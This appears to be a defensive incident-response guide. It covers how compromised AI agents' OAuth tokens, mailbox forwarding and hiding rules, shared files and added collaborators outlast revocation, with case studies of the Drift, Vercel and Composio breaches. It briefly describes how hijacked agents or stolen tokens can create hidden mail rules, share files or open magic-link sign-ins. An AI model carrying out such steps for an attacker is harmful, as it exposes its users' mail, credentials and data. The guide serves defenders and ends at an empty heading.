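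Services that keep a central record can also take time to enforce a revocation. MyFitnessPal warns that it may briefly accept a revoked token while the change reaches all its servers.

Credentials that keep working after the agent is removed can extend the compromise window, which runs from the attacker's first possible control to the last confirmed cut-off. If a responder revokes a refresh token at noon and an issued access token could last another hour, the window closes at one o'clock, unless the provider confirms that it ended the access token too. Investigators still need to check any activity under the agent's identity during that hour.

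### Salesloft Drift: revocation after twelve days

The attacker in the Drift case took customers' tokens from the vendor, so they didn't need the customers' passwords. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, traced the breach to Salesloft's GitHub account. The Record reports that the attacker had access to that account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens from there.

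The attackers began exporting data from Salesforce on 8 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google said the attacks stopped at that point. A customer that had taken the Drift chat window off its website on 9 August would have remained exposed, because the tokens were in Drift's systems and Salesforce still accepted them.

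Salesloft at first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to open Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Larsen and colleagues report that Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift. Some mail tokens may therefore have stayed usable for up to eight days after the first mass revocation. Google changed its advice, telling customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised, whichever service it gave access to.

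Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The often-quoted figure of 700 is closer to the number of customers who had to investigate than to the number confirmed as affected.

Revocation didn't invalidate the cloud keys and passwords in the exported records, which would keep working until their owners changed them. In late August, Mandiant said it hadn't seen anyone use these stolen credentials in its current investigations, but that was only days after the theft, and an attacker could still use them later.

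### Context.ai and Vercel: a grant to a discontinued product

The Vercel breach shows that a grant can remain long after people stop thinking about the product. Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. A Vercel employee connected a company Google account to it and chose "Allow All", according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

The theft began with a Context.ai employee's computer. The security firm Hudson Rock found that password-stealing malware had infected it in February 2026, and that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. In March, Context.ai detected an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, notified one customer and shut down both the environment and its consumer product. But the intruder had probably already copied users' OAuth tokens. The shutdown did not invalidate those copies, and Google would accept them until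 someone revoked the grants. Context.ai says it learned of the token theft only in April, partly from information provided by Vercel.

Vercel (2026) disclosed the breach on 19 April. The attacker had taken over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. There the attacker read customers' environment variables, the settings a hosted program loads when it runs, which often include database passwords and API keys. The variables were readable unless customers had marked them as sensitive. Vercel had encrypted the sensitive ones in a way that prevents anyone from reading them, and it found no evidence that the attacker saw them.

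News reports have linked the grant to a Chrome extension that is no longer in the store, but the link is doubtful. OX Security's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Vercel* (2026) says that the employee installed Context.ai's extension, and that the extension contained the client ID Vercel had published as an indicator of compromise. According to The Hacker News (2026), Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found a different client ID in the extension, with read access to Drive files. The two IDs begin with the same twelve digits, which identify the developer's Google project, so both seem to belong to Context.ai.

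Blasco's account fits the other evidence better. OX Security itself describes the extension's permission as read access to Drive, whereas Context.ai says the employee accepted "Allow All" when signing up for the Office Suite. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel mentions an extension. The store removed the extension on 27 March 2026, but Push Security notes that the reason is unclear. Context.ai may have requested the removal because it had discontinued the product, or Google may have acted as a precaution. The grant most likely came from the Office Suite sign-up, and the extension's role remains unconfirmed.

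Uninstalling the extension would have revoked neither grant. An administrator who searched only for the ID that Vercel published could also have missed the one that Blasco found. Push Security, which sells a tool for managing such connections, says it finds an average of 17 different AI applications connected to the Google and Microsoft accounts of each organisation it monitors. Even with far fewer, a trial from the previous summer would be easy to overlook.

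Vercel told customers that deleting a project or even a whole account wasn't enough, because a stolen database password would still open the database. Customers needed to rotate their exposed secrets before deleting anything. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 to review. One customer reported that OpenAI had notified them of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had existed only in Vercel. This is a single unconfirmed account, but the notice may have been an early warning, and such notices take little effort to investigate.

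Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, 180 days after it disclosed the breach. In that time it found a few more victims and some compromised accounts that it believes were unrelated to Context.ai.

### Composio: connections that the vendor couldn't revoke

Composio supplies connectors that let other companies' AI agents act in services such as GitHub and Gmail, so it holds tokens for many people who may never have heard of it. On 21 May 2026, an attacker got into an internal agent that Composio used to monitor its systems, and from there gained enough access to execute code in the environment where its connectors run.

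Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail, and no more than five for any other service. Together these were about 0.3% of the company's active connections. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to access Composio itself. Composio revoked those keys, then deleted every customer API key created before late on 22 May, including keys it had no particular reason to suspect. Customers' programs stopped working until they had new keys.

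Composio tells customers that deleting a connection "doesn't guarantee the token is dead at the provider". To revoke the token, the customer has to use a separate function, which asks the provider to refuse it. For an API key, the customer has to replace the key at the service that issued it. A customer who deleted a connection and saw it disappear from the dashboard could reasonably have believed that the credential no longer worked.

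Composio tried to do much of this itself and revoked tokens across about 100 types of connector. It said it couldn't revoke under 5% of connections, which could mean up to about 80,000 if the percentage refers to all active connections. It also couldn't revoke most connections that used API keys, and asked customers to have their own users replace the keys. Composio contacted more than 50 providers so that they could flag or revoke exposed credentials.

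Google's revocation service returned the error "token is not revocable" for some tokens that still validated. According to Composio, this happened when a Workspace administrator had approved the application, or when the vendor had deleted or disabled its OAuth client (the application's registration with Google). An administrator then has to remove the application in the Workspace console. A vendor that deletes its OAuth client as soon as it discovers a breach may therefore lose the ability to revoke the tokens it issued.

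One of the stolen GitHub tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. The company then obscured parts of the code, starting with the sign-in systems, to make what the attacker had read harder to use.

### Signing in with an emailed link

The 12 Gmail connections were a tiny part of the Composio breach, but mail tokens can open accounts that have no connection to the agent. Composio found that the attacker had used some employees' Gmail tokens to get into other internal systems by "magic link", where a service emails a link to the address a user enters and signs in whoever opens it. This method needs no password and is secure only if nobody but the owner can read the mailbox.

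An attacker with a stolen Gmail token can also get into other services that log users in through emailed links. The attacker requests a login link, reads the message through Gmail's API, which takes only permission to read mail, and opens the link on their own computer. Revoking the Gmail token afterwards doesn't end the resulting session, because that session belongs to the other service. Zenity's researchers had done something similar with emailed codes and a hijacked browser, and a real attacker used stolen tokens this way at Composio.

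To find sessions that an attacker opened in other services through the mailbox, investigators can search it, including the trash, for sign-in links, confirmation codes and password resets that arrived during the compromise window. An attacker with permission to change mail may have deleted these messages, so an empty search doesn't prove that no sessions were opened. The other services' sign-in records are better evidence. Responders should list the services that accept a link or a reset through that address, look for sign-ins from unfamiliar internet addresses, and end every open session in any service where they can't rule out a compromise. Composio published a list of internet addresses that the attacker had used, which its customers can compare with their own logs. Composio also recommends turning off sign-in by emailed link for secondary systems.

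## How do mailbox rules and mail forwarding outlast a password reset?

An attacker who has lost every credential can still receive the victim's mail. CERT NZ's *Mitigating the impact of incidents in M365*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency response team, describes how this happens in Microsoft 365. An employee types a password into a phishing page. The attacker signs in, sends spam from the account and creates an inbox rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address. After the employer resets the password, the attacker can no longer sign in to send spam, but the rule keeps forwarding every message the employee receives.

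A mailbox rule is an instruction stored on the mail server. When an incoming message matches the rule's conditions, the server carries out the rule's action. Nobody has to be signed in for this to happen, so the server has no password or token to check. This is useful for ordinary rules, such as one that files newsletters, which should keep working while the owner is on holiday and after the owner changes a password.

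The attacker in CERT NZ's example used a phished password, but a hijacked agent could create the same rule, and the server would apply it in the same way. An assistant extension can open the mail settings in the user's session, and an agent with an OAuth grant can create rules if its scopes cover mail settings. In the real attacks described below, people or scripts created the rules from stolen accounts, and none of these attacks involved a hijacked agent.

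### Rules that leak mail and rules that hide it

Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, distinguishes between forwarding and hiding rules in *Email Hiding Rules*. A forwarding rule sends mail to another mailbox, while a hiding rule changes what the owner sees in their own. Attackers create both in the same settings, but the rules have different effects after a password reset.

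A forwarding rule can help the attacker regain access. Red Canary's *Email Forwarding Rule* gives the example of a rule that forwards only messages about password resets. An attacker locked out of the mailbox could still ask another service to reset the victim's password there, and the rule would forward the reset link. Responders who search a mailbox for sign-in links and confirmation codes should therefore search up to the time they removed the rule, even if they reset the mailbox password days earlier.

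A hiding rule deletes messages, marks them as read or moves them to a folder that people rarely open, such as Archive, Conversation History or RSS Subscriptions, but doesn't send them to the attacker. According to MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2021), the hacking group FIN4 set up rules that deleted messages containing words such as "hacked", "phish" and "malware". Another group, Scattered Spider, targeted the mailboxes of security staff and deleted messages from their security vendors.

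*Mailbox rules in O365*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, describes a payroll fraud in which the attacker used mailbox rules to hide messages. The attacker took over an accounting specialist's account and created a rule that archived any message with "FW: Payment Receipt" in the subject. The attacker then sent a phishing email with that subject to 45 colleagues, so any reply warning the specialist went straight to the archive. One recipient, the chief executive's assistant, opened the attachment and lost control of their account too. In that account, the attacker hid messages about "Payroll enrollment" and then wrote to the payroll department under that subject.

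Hiding rules can keep hiding mail after the attacker is locked out of the mailbox. If the attacker still has a session open in another service, a rule may delete that service's warnings. It may also delete the security team's messages to the victim, which are likely to contain words such as "phishing" or "compromised". Phoning the user is safer until someone has checked the rules.

Responders should check the folder a rule used before cleaning it up, because its contents show what the attacker wanted to hide. In another of Proofpoint's cases, a rule moved all mail from the email provider Zoho to RSS Subscriptions. The attacker had used the victim's business address to open a Zoho account, then registered a lookalike of the employer's domain with a zero in place of the letter O. The attacker then joined a conversation with a supplier about a payment and copied in addresses at the lookalike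 domain. The employer suspended the victim's account and changed the password a few days later, but Proofpoint thinks the lookalike account probably still works. Cleaning the mailbox can't close an address at another company, so someone has to warn the supplier.

Attackers can also delete messages by hand, so they may have hidden messages even if the mailbox has no hiding rule. In one case Microsoft investigated, the attacker replied to people who questioned a phishing email, then deleted the questions and the replies.

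MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists email forwarding rules (T1114.003) under collection and email hiding rules (T1564.008) under defence evasion, but neither under persistence. Yet MITRE's *Email Collection* (2020) says that forwarding rules can preserve access to a victim's mail after administrators reset the credentials. A team that checks only ATT&CK's persistence entries will miss both kinds of rule.

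### One keyword rule over two weeks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a mailbox receives 200 messages a day and 3% of them contain the word "invoice". A rule that forwards those messages sends out:

- 200 × 0.03 = 6 messages a day
- 6 × 14 = 84 messages in two weeks, out of 2,800 received

If the employer resets the password at the end of the third day, 18 messages have already gone out. The other 66 go out after the reset, when everyone may believe the incident is over.

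Forwarding the whole mailbox would send out all 2,800 messages, and someone might notice the extra traffic. Six forwarded messages a day are easy to miss, and those six are the ones a payment fraudster would want. The attacker would also see more than the 84 forwarded messages, because replies often quote earlier messages.

### How common are malicious rules?

Proofpoint found at least one malicious mailbox rule in about 10% of the accounts that attackers took over in the last quarter of 2025. The attackers created these rules shortly after getting in, the fastest in about five seconds, which suggests a script. Proofpoint doesn't say how many accounts it studied, and the true share may be higher because its figure leaves out rules created later.

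Red Canary counted 527 threats involving forwarding rules in its 2025 data, affecting 9.2% of its customers. Forwarding rules were its sixth most common technique, though they appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the more than 110,000 threats in Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026). Rules that hide email appeared in 428 threats and affected 8.3% of customers. The two counts can't simply be added, since one incident may involve both kinds of rule.

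Proofpoint's figure is a share of hijacked accounts, while Red Canary's similar figure is a share of organisations, so Proofpoint's is more useful to someone cleaning up a hijacked account. It implies that most such accounts have no malicious rule, but one in ten is common enough to justify checking all of them. Neither company gives separate figures for Gmail or for hijacked AI agents.

Attackers often give their rules very short names. The five most common in Proofpoint's data were a single full stop (16%), three full stops (8.5%), two full stops (8%), one semicolon (6%) and three semicolons (4%). A search for those five names alone would have found only 42.5% of the malicious rules. Red Canary also saw names that could pass for an employee's own, such as "mail", "new" and "IT", so responders have to read what each rule does.

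### Microsoft 365: the settings to check

Users can create inbox rules in Outlook, on the web, or with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. If an agent with an OAuth grant created the rule, the agent's permissions might include `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, according to Push Security's *What to do if you find a malicious mail rule in Microsoft 365*. An assistant extension doesn't need that permission because it acts as the user on Outlook's web pages.

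Users can see their ordinary rules in Outlook's settings, and Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, advises all users to check them after changing a password. ManageEngine, which sells a reporting tool, says in *How to view user mailbox rules in Microsoft 365* that administrators need PowerShell to see users' inbox rules because neither of the two main admin centres shows them.

Microsoft tells responders to run two commands. `Get-InboxRule` lists the rules in a mailbox, and `Get-Mailbox` shows forwarding set on the mailbox itself, which doesn't appear among the rules. These are the properties to read:

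| Property | Command | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| RedirectTo | `Get-InboxRule` | If filled in, the message goes to the named recipient and not to this mailbox |
| ForwardTo | `Get-InboxRule` | If filled in, the rule forwards the message to the named recipient |
| ForwardAsAttachmentTo | `Get-InboxRule` | If filled in, the rule forwards the message as an attachment |
| ForwardingAddress | `Get-Mailbox` | If filled in, mail goes to a recipient inside the organisation |
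| ForwardingSmtpAddress | `Get-Mailbox` | If filled in, mail goes to a recipient outside the organisation |
| DeliverToMailboxAndForward | `Get-Mailbox` | If true, the user also receives the mail; if false, only the forwarding recipient does |

If the last property is false, the user may complain that mail has stopped arriving. If it is true, the mailbox looks normal.

The `Get-InboxRule` command that Microsoft suggests prints each rule's name, identifier, status (on or off) and forwarding properties. A rule that only deletes security alerts would show blank forwarding properties, so a hurried responder might think it harmless. For any rule the user can't explain, responders should run Microsoft's other command, which prints everything about a single rule, and look for the three properties Red Canary associates with hiding: `DeleteMessage`, `MarkAsRead` and `MoveToFolder`.

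Attackers can alter a mailbox rule so that it doesn't show in Outlook, on the web or in most administration tools, although the server still applies it. Responders can find these rules by adding the `-IncludeHidden` switch to `Get-InboxRule`, as Microsoft's instructions do. While repairing a hacked account, a consultant at Sikich, a professional services firm, used the switch to find hidden rules that didn't appear in Outlook or an ordinary PowerShell listing. Sikich also recommends Outlook's `/cleanrules` command to clear them, but responders should save a copy of the rules first because they are evidence.

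Every mailbox has one hidden rule by default, called Junk E-mail Rule, as Zhang explained to an administrator in *how to delete a rule* on Microsoft's support forum. Responders should query the mailbox directly instead of relying on the audit log, which doesn't record the creation of some hidden rules, according to Office Watch, a site about Microsoft's office software. If they still suspect tampering, MITRE suggests using a MAPI editor, a program that displays the mailbox's underlying data.

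Users can set mailbox-level forwarding on their own mailboxes, and administrators can set it on any mailbox. To remove it, an administrator uses `Set-Mailbox` to clear both forwarding addresses. If both are set, Microsoft forwards mail only to the internal address, so clearing only that one would start sending mail to the external address.

A user or administrator can give a colleague access to a mailbox, as managers often do for their assistants. The colleague signs in with their own account, so resetting the mailbox owner's password doesn't remove their access. CERT NZ tells responders to remove mailbox permissions and delegations after a compromise. Administrators can list permissions on the whole mailbox with `Get-MailboxPermission` and delete them with `Remove-MailboxPermission`. They should check with the owner before deleting any, because some will be legitimate.

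Administrators can create rules that apply to all of an organisation's mail, which Microsoft calls transport rules or mail flow rules. MITRE reports that the hacking group LAPSUS$ used one to send every message entering or leaving an organisation to an account the group had created. Checking individual mailboxes would not reveal such a rule. `Get-TransportRule` lists them, and administrators can switch one off with `Disable-TransportRule` while they investigate, then delete it with `Remove-TransportRule`. An agent would need an administrator's rights to create one, so a malicious transport rule means that an administrator's account or session was compromised. *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* (2025), from the US cyber security agency CISA, advises replacing the mail administrators' credentials when this happens.

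The audit log can show who created a rule and through which application. Red Canary recommends searching for `New-InboxRule`, `Set-InboxRule`, `Set-Mailbox` and `UpdateInboxRules`. The last usually appears when someone uses the desktop version of Outlook, and a search for `New-InboxRule` alone would miss it. Some entries include an application ID, which should help identify a mail agent that created the rule through an OAuth grant. If an assistant extension created the rule, the entry would probably look as though the user had done it in Outlook on the web.

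### Gmail: what an agent can and can't change

Google restricts what agents can do to mail settings through an OAuth grant:

| Setting | What it does | What an agent needs | Where the user removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Archives, deletes, marks as read, labels or forwards matching messages | `gmail.settings.basic` | Filters and Blocked Addresses tab |
| Automatic forwarding | Sends all new mail except spam to another address | `gmail.settings.sharing` and domain-wide authority | Forwarding and POP/IMAP tab |
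| Delegate | Lets another account read, send and delete mail | `gmail.settings.sharing` and domain-wide authority | Accounts tab |
| Send-as address | Lets the user send mail under another address | `gmail.settings.sharing` and domain-wide authority | Accounts tab |

According to Google's *Method* page on automatic forwarding, only a service account (an identity that belongs to a program) with domain-wide authority can change the setting. The same restriction applies to adding delegates and send-as addresses. Administrators give this authority to the service account, so an assistant that one employee has connected to Gmail doesn't have it.

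Google appears to enforce the rule strictly. In *Manage delegates on Google accounts*, a user of the automation service Make describes trying to read the list of delegates through an ordinary OAuth connection that had every Gmail scope. Google refused, saying that only service accounts with domain-wide authority could do so. A script that responders write to list delegates will also be refused unless it uses such an account.

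Some vendors get this authority. In *Google Workspace Domain-wide Delegation*, Trelica asks a customer's most senior administrator to authorise both Gmail settings scopes so that its software can set forwarding addresses and assign delegates. This is reasonable for software that helps companies manage departing employees' accounts, but someone who broke into a vendor with this authority could change the mail settings of many people who had never heard of the vendor. Administrators can review these authorisations in the Google Admin console, under Security > Access and data control > API Controls > Manage Domain Wide Delegation.

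None of these limits applies to an assistant extension, which doesn't go through Google's API.

An agent with `gmail.settings.basic` can create a filter that archives or deletes mail without anyone else's approval. But according to Google's *Manage Gmail filters*, a filter can forward messages only to a verified address. To verify an address, its owner has to open a link that Google sends there.

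Google's *Gmail now requires verification of forwarding addresses when using filters or autoforwarding* (2010) describes verification as proof that the user has permission to forward mail to an address. This protects the address's owner from unwanted mail but does much less for the victim, because an attacker who owns the address can open the verification link. In 2010 Google also exempted business and education customers when they forwarded mail within their own domain, and its current documentation still refers to addresses that need no verification. An attacker who controls a colleague's mailbox may therefore be able to forward the victim's mail there without verifying the address.

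A filter can also keep a sender's messages out of the spam folder, which would let later hostile messages reach the inbox and any agent that reads it.

Gmail displays a notice when forwarding is on, even if a filter forwards only some messages. But Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* says the notice lasts only a week. If an investigation starts on the tenth day, the notice is gone, and someone who reads mail mostly through an assistant may never have seen it.

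The "Disable forwarding" option turns off automatic forwarding of the whole mailbox, but filters can still forward mail until the user deletes them. The user should also remove the attacker's address from the list of forwarding addresses so that nobody can use it in a new filter without verifying it again.

A Gmail delegate can read, send and delete messages but can't change the password. A delegate added through Google's API must belong to the same Workspace organisation, so an outsider would need control of a colleague's account. Responders would then have to secure that account as well as remove the delegate.

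Users at an organisation can also make a whole group a delegate. Anyone who later joins the group can open the mailbox, even though its list of delegates doesn't change. If the list includes a group, responders need to check who belongs to it and who joined during the compromise window.

A **send-as address** lets a Gmail user send mail under another address, such as that of a shared sales team. If an attacker controls that address, replies to mail the user sends under it could go to the attacker, although the address doesn't let anyone read the mailbox. Gmail may send a verification message to a new address, but an attacker who owns the address can confirm it. Users should delete any send-as addresses they don't recognise.

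### Deleting a rule so that it doesn't come back

If responders delete a rule while the attacker still has access, it may reappear within seconds. CISA advises blocking the user's sign-in, resetting the password, revoking session tokens and recording the forwarding address before removing the rule. In Microsoft 365, the user also has to delete app passwords, which a password reset doesn't revoke.

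The rule is still forwarding mail, so CISA recommends disabling it while the investigation continues. Disabling it stops the leak and preserves the rule as evidence. An attacker who still has access can turn the rule back on, but the responder loses little by disabling it.

Microsoft's *Set-InboxRule* warns that changing any inbox rule through PowerShell, even just disabling one, deletes the user's client-side rules, which Outlook applies on the user's own computer. According to Windows OS Hub, a site for system administrators, `Get-InboxRule` doesn't list client-side rules, so its output can't be used to back them up. Responders should record these rules from Outlook on the user's computer before changing anything.

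Some of the rules will be legitimate, and removing those can disrupt the user's work. This is a particular problem with AI agents, since a mail assistant may have created dozens of filters to sort the inbox at the user's request (Gmail allows up to 1,000). Responders can't safely assume that all the agent's rules are malicious, or that the ones it created before the attack are harmless. The user can usually identify the rules they wanted, and responders can check whether the rest were created during the compromise window.

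The forwarding address may lead to other victims, because an attacker who has taken over several accounts may forward mail from all of them to the same address. The Microsoft 365 Extractor Suite, a set of tools for investigators, can export the inbox rules of every licensed mailbox in an organisation, and responders can search the export for the address. CISA suggests adding a suspicious destination's domain to the organisation's DNS blocklist, and administrators can block external forwarding.

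If a deleted rule reappears after the attacker's sessions and tokens are gone, some other program may be restoring it. CISA mentions malware on the user's device and automated workflows in Microsoft 365 as possible causes. Responders should list the rules again, including hidden ones, a day or two after the clean-up.

Deleting the rule doesn't retrieve the mail it has already sent. In Microsoft 365, Message Trace can show which messages went to the forwarding address. If any of them contained passwords, keys or sign-in links, responders should treat those as stolen. If any contained invoices or bank details, someone should warn the other people in those conversations, since the attacker can use that information without access to the mailbox.

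## How do shared documents and added collaborators keep access open?

An attacker with access to a shared file can keep opening it, read later versions and, with editing rights, change it. They can do this from their own account, without the victim's credentials, and some links work without any account.

### Who can open a file in Google Drive

According to Google, each entry on a file's or folder's permission list has a type, which defines who gets access, and a role, such as reader, commenter or writer. The type can be one person, a group, everyone in a domain, or anyone. To share a file with a person, an application supplies only a role and an email address.

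If a permission's type is "anyone", everybody who has the link can open the file. Highline College's *Guide to Google Permissions* notes that they don't need to log in. The permissions list shows one entry for the link, no matter how many people have received it.

Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing* says that the owner and anyone with edit access can change a file's permissions. An attacker who has been added as an editor could therefore add a second account before responders remove the first, so responders should check the whole sharing list, not just delete the address they already know. Owners can stop editors from changing permissions, but the setting covers only the file, so someone who can edit the folder containing it can still share the whole folder.

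Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access* explains that anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything inside it. The exception is a subfolder set to "limited access", which only its owner and people added to it directly can open. An attacker who was added directly to such a subfolder keeps access to it even after being removed from the parent folder.

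Responders may mistake a recent change by Google for an attacker's work. In April 2026, Google began converting older restrictions on single files to the limited access setting, according to its *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026). Converted items show that Google Drive applied the limit, and nobody gained or lost access in the conversion.

An attacker can also transfer a file to a new owner. With a Google work account, the new owner must belong to the same organisation but doesn't have to accept the transfer, so an attacker who controls two colleagues' accounts could move files from one to the other. The old owner becomes an editor, and the new owner can remove them. An administrator can transfer the files back, but Google warns that the previous owner, in this case the second colleague, can still edit them. Responders therefore have to remove the second colleague's editing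 rights or secure that account.

An attacker who controls a personal account can offer ownership of a document to an outsider who also has a personal account. The outsider has to accept the transfer, but becomes an editor as soon as the request is sent. The victim can cancel the request only until the outsider accepts.

### SharePoint, OneDrive and guest accounts

In both of Microsoft's file services, people can get access to a file directly, through a folder or site, or through a link. Microsoft describes three kinds of link. An "Anyone" link works for anyone who has it, and they don't need to sign in. A "People in your organization" link works only for signed-in members, so an outsider would need a member's account to use it. A "Specific people" link works only for the people the sender named, who can include outsiders.

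Deleting an Anyone link ends access for everyone who used it, unless they also have access directly or through the parent folder. Microsoft tells owners to change inherited access at the folder or site. To find the links, the user can open the "Shared" page in OneDrive, choose "By me", and select "Manage access" for each item.

Sharing a file with a named outsider now also creates a guest account, an entry for that person in the organisation's directory. Previously, outsiders could open files without a directory account by typing a code that Microsoft emailed to them. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of SharePoint One-Time Passcode* (2026), new shares began using guest accounts in May and June 2026, and Microsoft scheduled the old method to end between mid-October and the end of November.

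An outsider with an old link and no guest account now gets an "access denied" message, but the link is still on the file. If an employee shares any file, folder or site with the outsider's email address, Microsoft creates the guest account and restores access to everything shared with that address earlier. A link that has failed can therefore work again a month later, when a colleague sends an ordinary document to an attacker posing as a supplier. Responders should delete the link as well as the guest account, even if the link already fails.

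Guest accounts are useful to defenders because administrators can list them and, as Microsoft notes, apply policies to them such as multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication won't keep out an attacker who opened the guest account, since the attacker can complete the check. Anyone links don't require a guest account, and Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the change doesn't affect them.

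### What happens when the victim's account is suspended or deleted

Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* says that collaborators can still view and edit files shared by a suspended employee's account. Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion* says that blocking a user's sign-in or removing their licence doesn't start the clean-up of their OneDrive. Responders should therefore assume that outsiders can still open the user's shared files after either step.

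When an administrator deletes a Google Workspace user, Google keeps that user's files for 20 days, but nobody can open them unless an administrator restores the user. Files that colleagues own stay where they are, and so do files in shared drives, which belong to the organisation. If the agent shared one of those files with an outsider, deleting the user doesn't remove the outsider's access.

Some small teams sign up for Google's services by verifying an email address instead of a domain. If such a team removes a user, Google turns the account into a personal one, and the user keeps any files that nobody transferred. The team can no longer manage those files or see who has access to them.

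According to Microsoft, other people can still open the shared files in a deleted user's OneDrive for 30 days by default, though organisations can change this period. The OneDrive then spends 93 days in a recycle bin, where nobody can open the shared files.

Deleting the account is therefore a poor way to end a share. It can also destroy evidence, because Google stops applying legal retention rules to a deleted user's data and can purge it immediately. Moving the shared file to the trash isn't much better. In Google Drive, people with access can still copy a trashed file until the owner deletes it permanently.

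### One removal or 400

If a hijacked agent gives an attacker's account edit access to a victim's folder of 400 files, the files inherit that permission. Removing it from the folder ends the attacker's access to all 400.

If the agent shared the files one at a time, as Zenity's code seems to have done in its Drive test, there are 400 separate permissions. A person who needs 20 seconds for each removal would take 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours, and could easily miss one. A script is faster and more reliable:

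1. List every file the user owns, including those in the trash.
2. Request each file's permissions, and pick out the entries for outside addresses, groups and "anyone".
3. Save the file, the address and the role for each entry, both as evidence and so that someone can restore a legitimate share.
4. Ask the user which entries they recognise, then delete the rest. Google recommends sending such changes in batches.
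5. List the permissions again to confirm that the entries are gone.

The script also needs to tell direct permissions from inherited ones. Drive's `permissionDetails` field shows whether each permission is inherited. If the attacker had access through the folder and also directly to 30 of the files, removing the folder permission would end access to 370 files and leave 30 open. An older script may instead try to remove the inherited permission from each file. Google now returns an error for these requests, so the script could get an error for all 400 files while the folder stays open.

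While the script runs, an administrator can turn off sharing outside the organisation. Google recommends this setting to small teams that want to keep a removed user out of files shared directly with that user. It would also interrupt work with genuine partners, so it suits emergencies better than everyday use.

### Collaborators, deploy keys, chat guests, calendars and groups

Other services have their own lists of people and keys, which responders have to check separately.

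| Addition | Who can see it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository collaborator | Repository administrators | Remove the person in the repository's settings |
| Deploy key | Repository administrators, under Settings > Deploy keys | Delete the key |
| Chat guest | Members of the chat, in its member list; administrators, in the directory | Remove the guest from the chat and suspend or delete the guest account |
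| Shared calendar | The calendar's owner, in its sharing settings | Remove the person from the list |
| Group member | The group's managers and administrators | Remove the person from the group |

GitHub collaborators, like the outside editors of a file, sign in with their own accounts. Deploy keys, which belong to a repository and not to a user, have no timed expiry, according to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024). GitHub says an attacker who has a deploy key with write access can take the same actions as an organisation member with admin access.

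Revoking the agent's token sometimes removes the deploy keys it created. GitHub deletes a key when someone deletes the personal access token, or revokes the OAuth app token, that created it. Regenerating the personal access token doesn't delete the key, and neither does revoking a GitHub App user token. Few responders will know which kind of token an agent used, so it is simpler to check the deploy keys of every repository the agent could administer. Organisations can also restrict deploy keys by policy, which may disable existing keys, including those that legitimate servers need.

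Chat guests can be hard to remove. Google Workspace administrators can find guests under Directory > Guests, but employees can invite deleted guests back. If an administrator suspends someone's account during a Google Chat conversation, that person can keep taking part until the session ends. Microsoft Teams guests are in the same directory as guests who received a file, so responders should check what else a guest can reach before closing the case.

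An outsider with access to a calendar may see who the victim is meeting and, in many cases, the links for joining. Suspending the victim's account doesn't remove events from invitees' calendars. Google scheduled a change for early 2026 so that deleting a user also deletes the calendars they own, including group calendars. This would end an outsider's access, but colleagues would lose the calendars too.

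Group membership is the easiest of these to overlook. A new member of the finance group can open any folder shared with the group, but the folder's permission list still shows only "finance". Responders therefore need to check recent additions to each group as well as file permissions. Groups that a user created remain after an administrator deletes the user, even if that user was the only member.

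### The log events that record a new share

Microsoft says audit logging is on by default in Microsoft 365. The log has a separate event for each way of sharing a file. Google's log describes a sharing change in a set of fields, including who gained or lost access.

| Service | Event or field | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and OneDrive | `SharingSet` | A share with someone already in the directory, including an existing guest |
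| SharePoint and OneDrive | `AnonymousLinkCreated`, `AnonymousLinkUsed` | A new Anyone link, and someone opening a file through one |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | `SecureLinkCreated`, `AddedToSecureLink` | A new Specific people link, and each person added to it |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | `SharingInvitationCreated`, `SharingInvitationAccepted` | An invitation to an outsider, usually to a whole site, and its acceptance |
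| SharePoint | `AddedToGroup` | A person added to a SharePoint group |
| Google Drive | Visibility and Prior visibility | Who could open the item after and before the change |
| Google Drive | Target | The user whose access changed |
| GitHub | `repo.add_member` | A new repository collaborator |

To list files shared outside the organisation, Microsoft suggests selecting four events (the invitation, the Anyone link and the two for Specific people links) and keeping only records whose recipient is a guest. This search could miss an attacker's share in two ways. An Anyone link has no named recipient, so the guest filter will probably drop it. And once an outsider has a guest account, later shares with them can appear as `SharingSet`, which isn't among the four events. It is safer to search all the sharing events for guests and search separately for `AnonymousLinkCreated`.

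In the Google Admin console, administrators can filter the Drive log for items whose visibility is "Shared externally". Google's *Drive log events* says this includes files shared with any group that allows outside members, even if the group has none. The search covers only the last seven days by default, so an investigation that starts two weeks after the first share would miss it unless the administrator changes the dates.

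The Drive log also has fields for the application's name and OAuth client ID, which can separate an agent's actions from the user's own. As with mailbox rules, this helps with an agent that has an OAuth grant but probably not with an assistant extension. The GitHub collaborator event comes from an older edition of the documentation. GitHub's current list includes fields for the token and the type of programmatic access, which may help investigators match an entry to the agent.

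### Copies that nobody can take back

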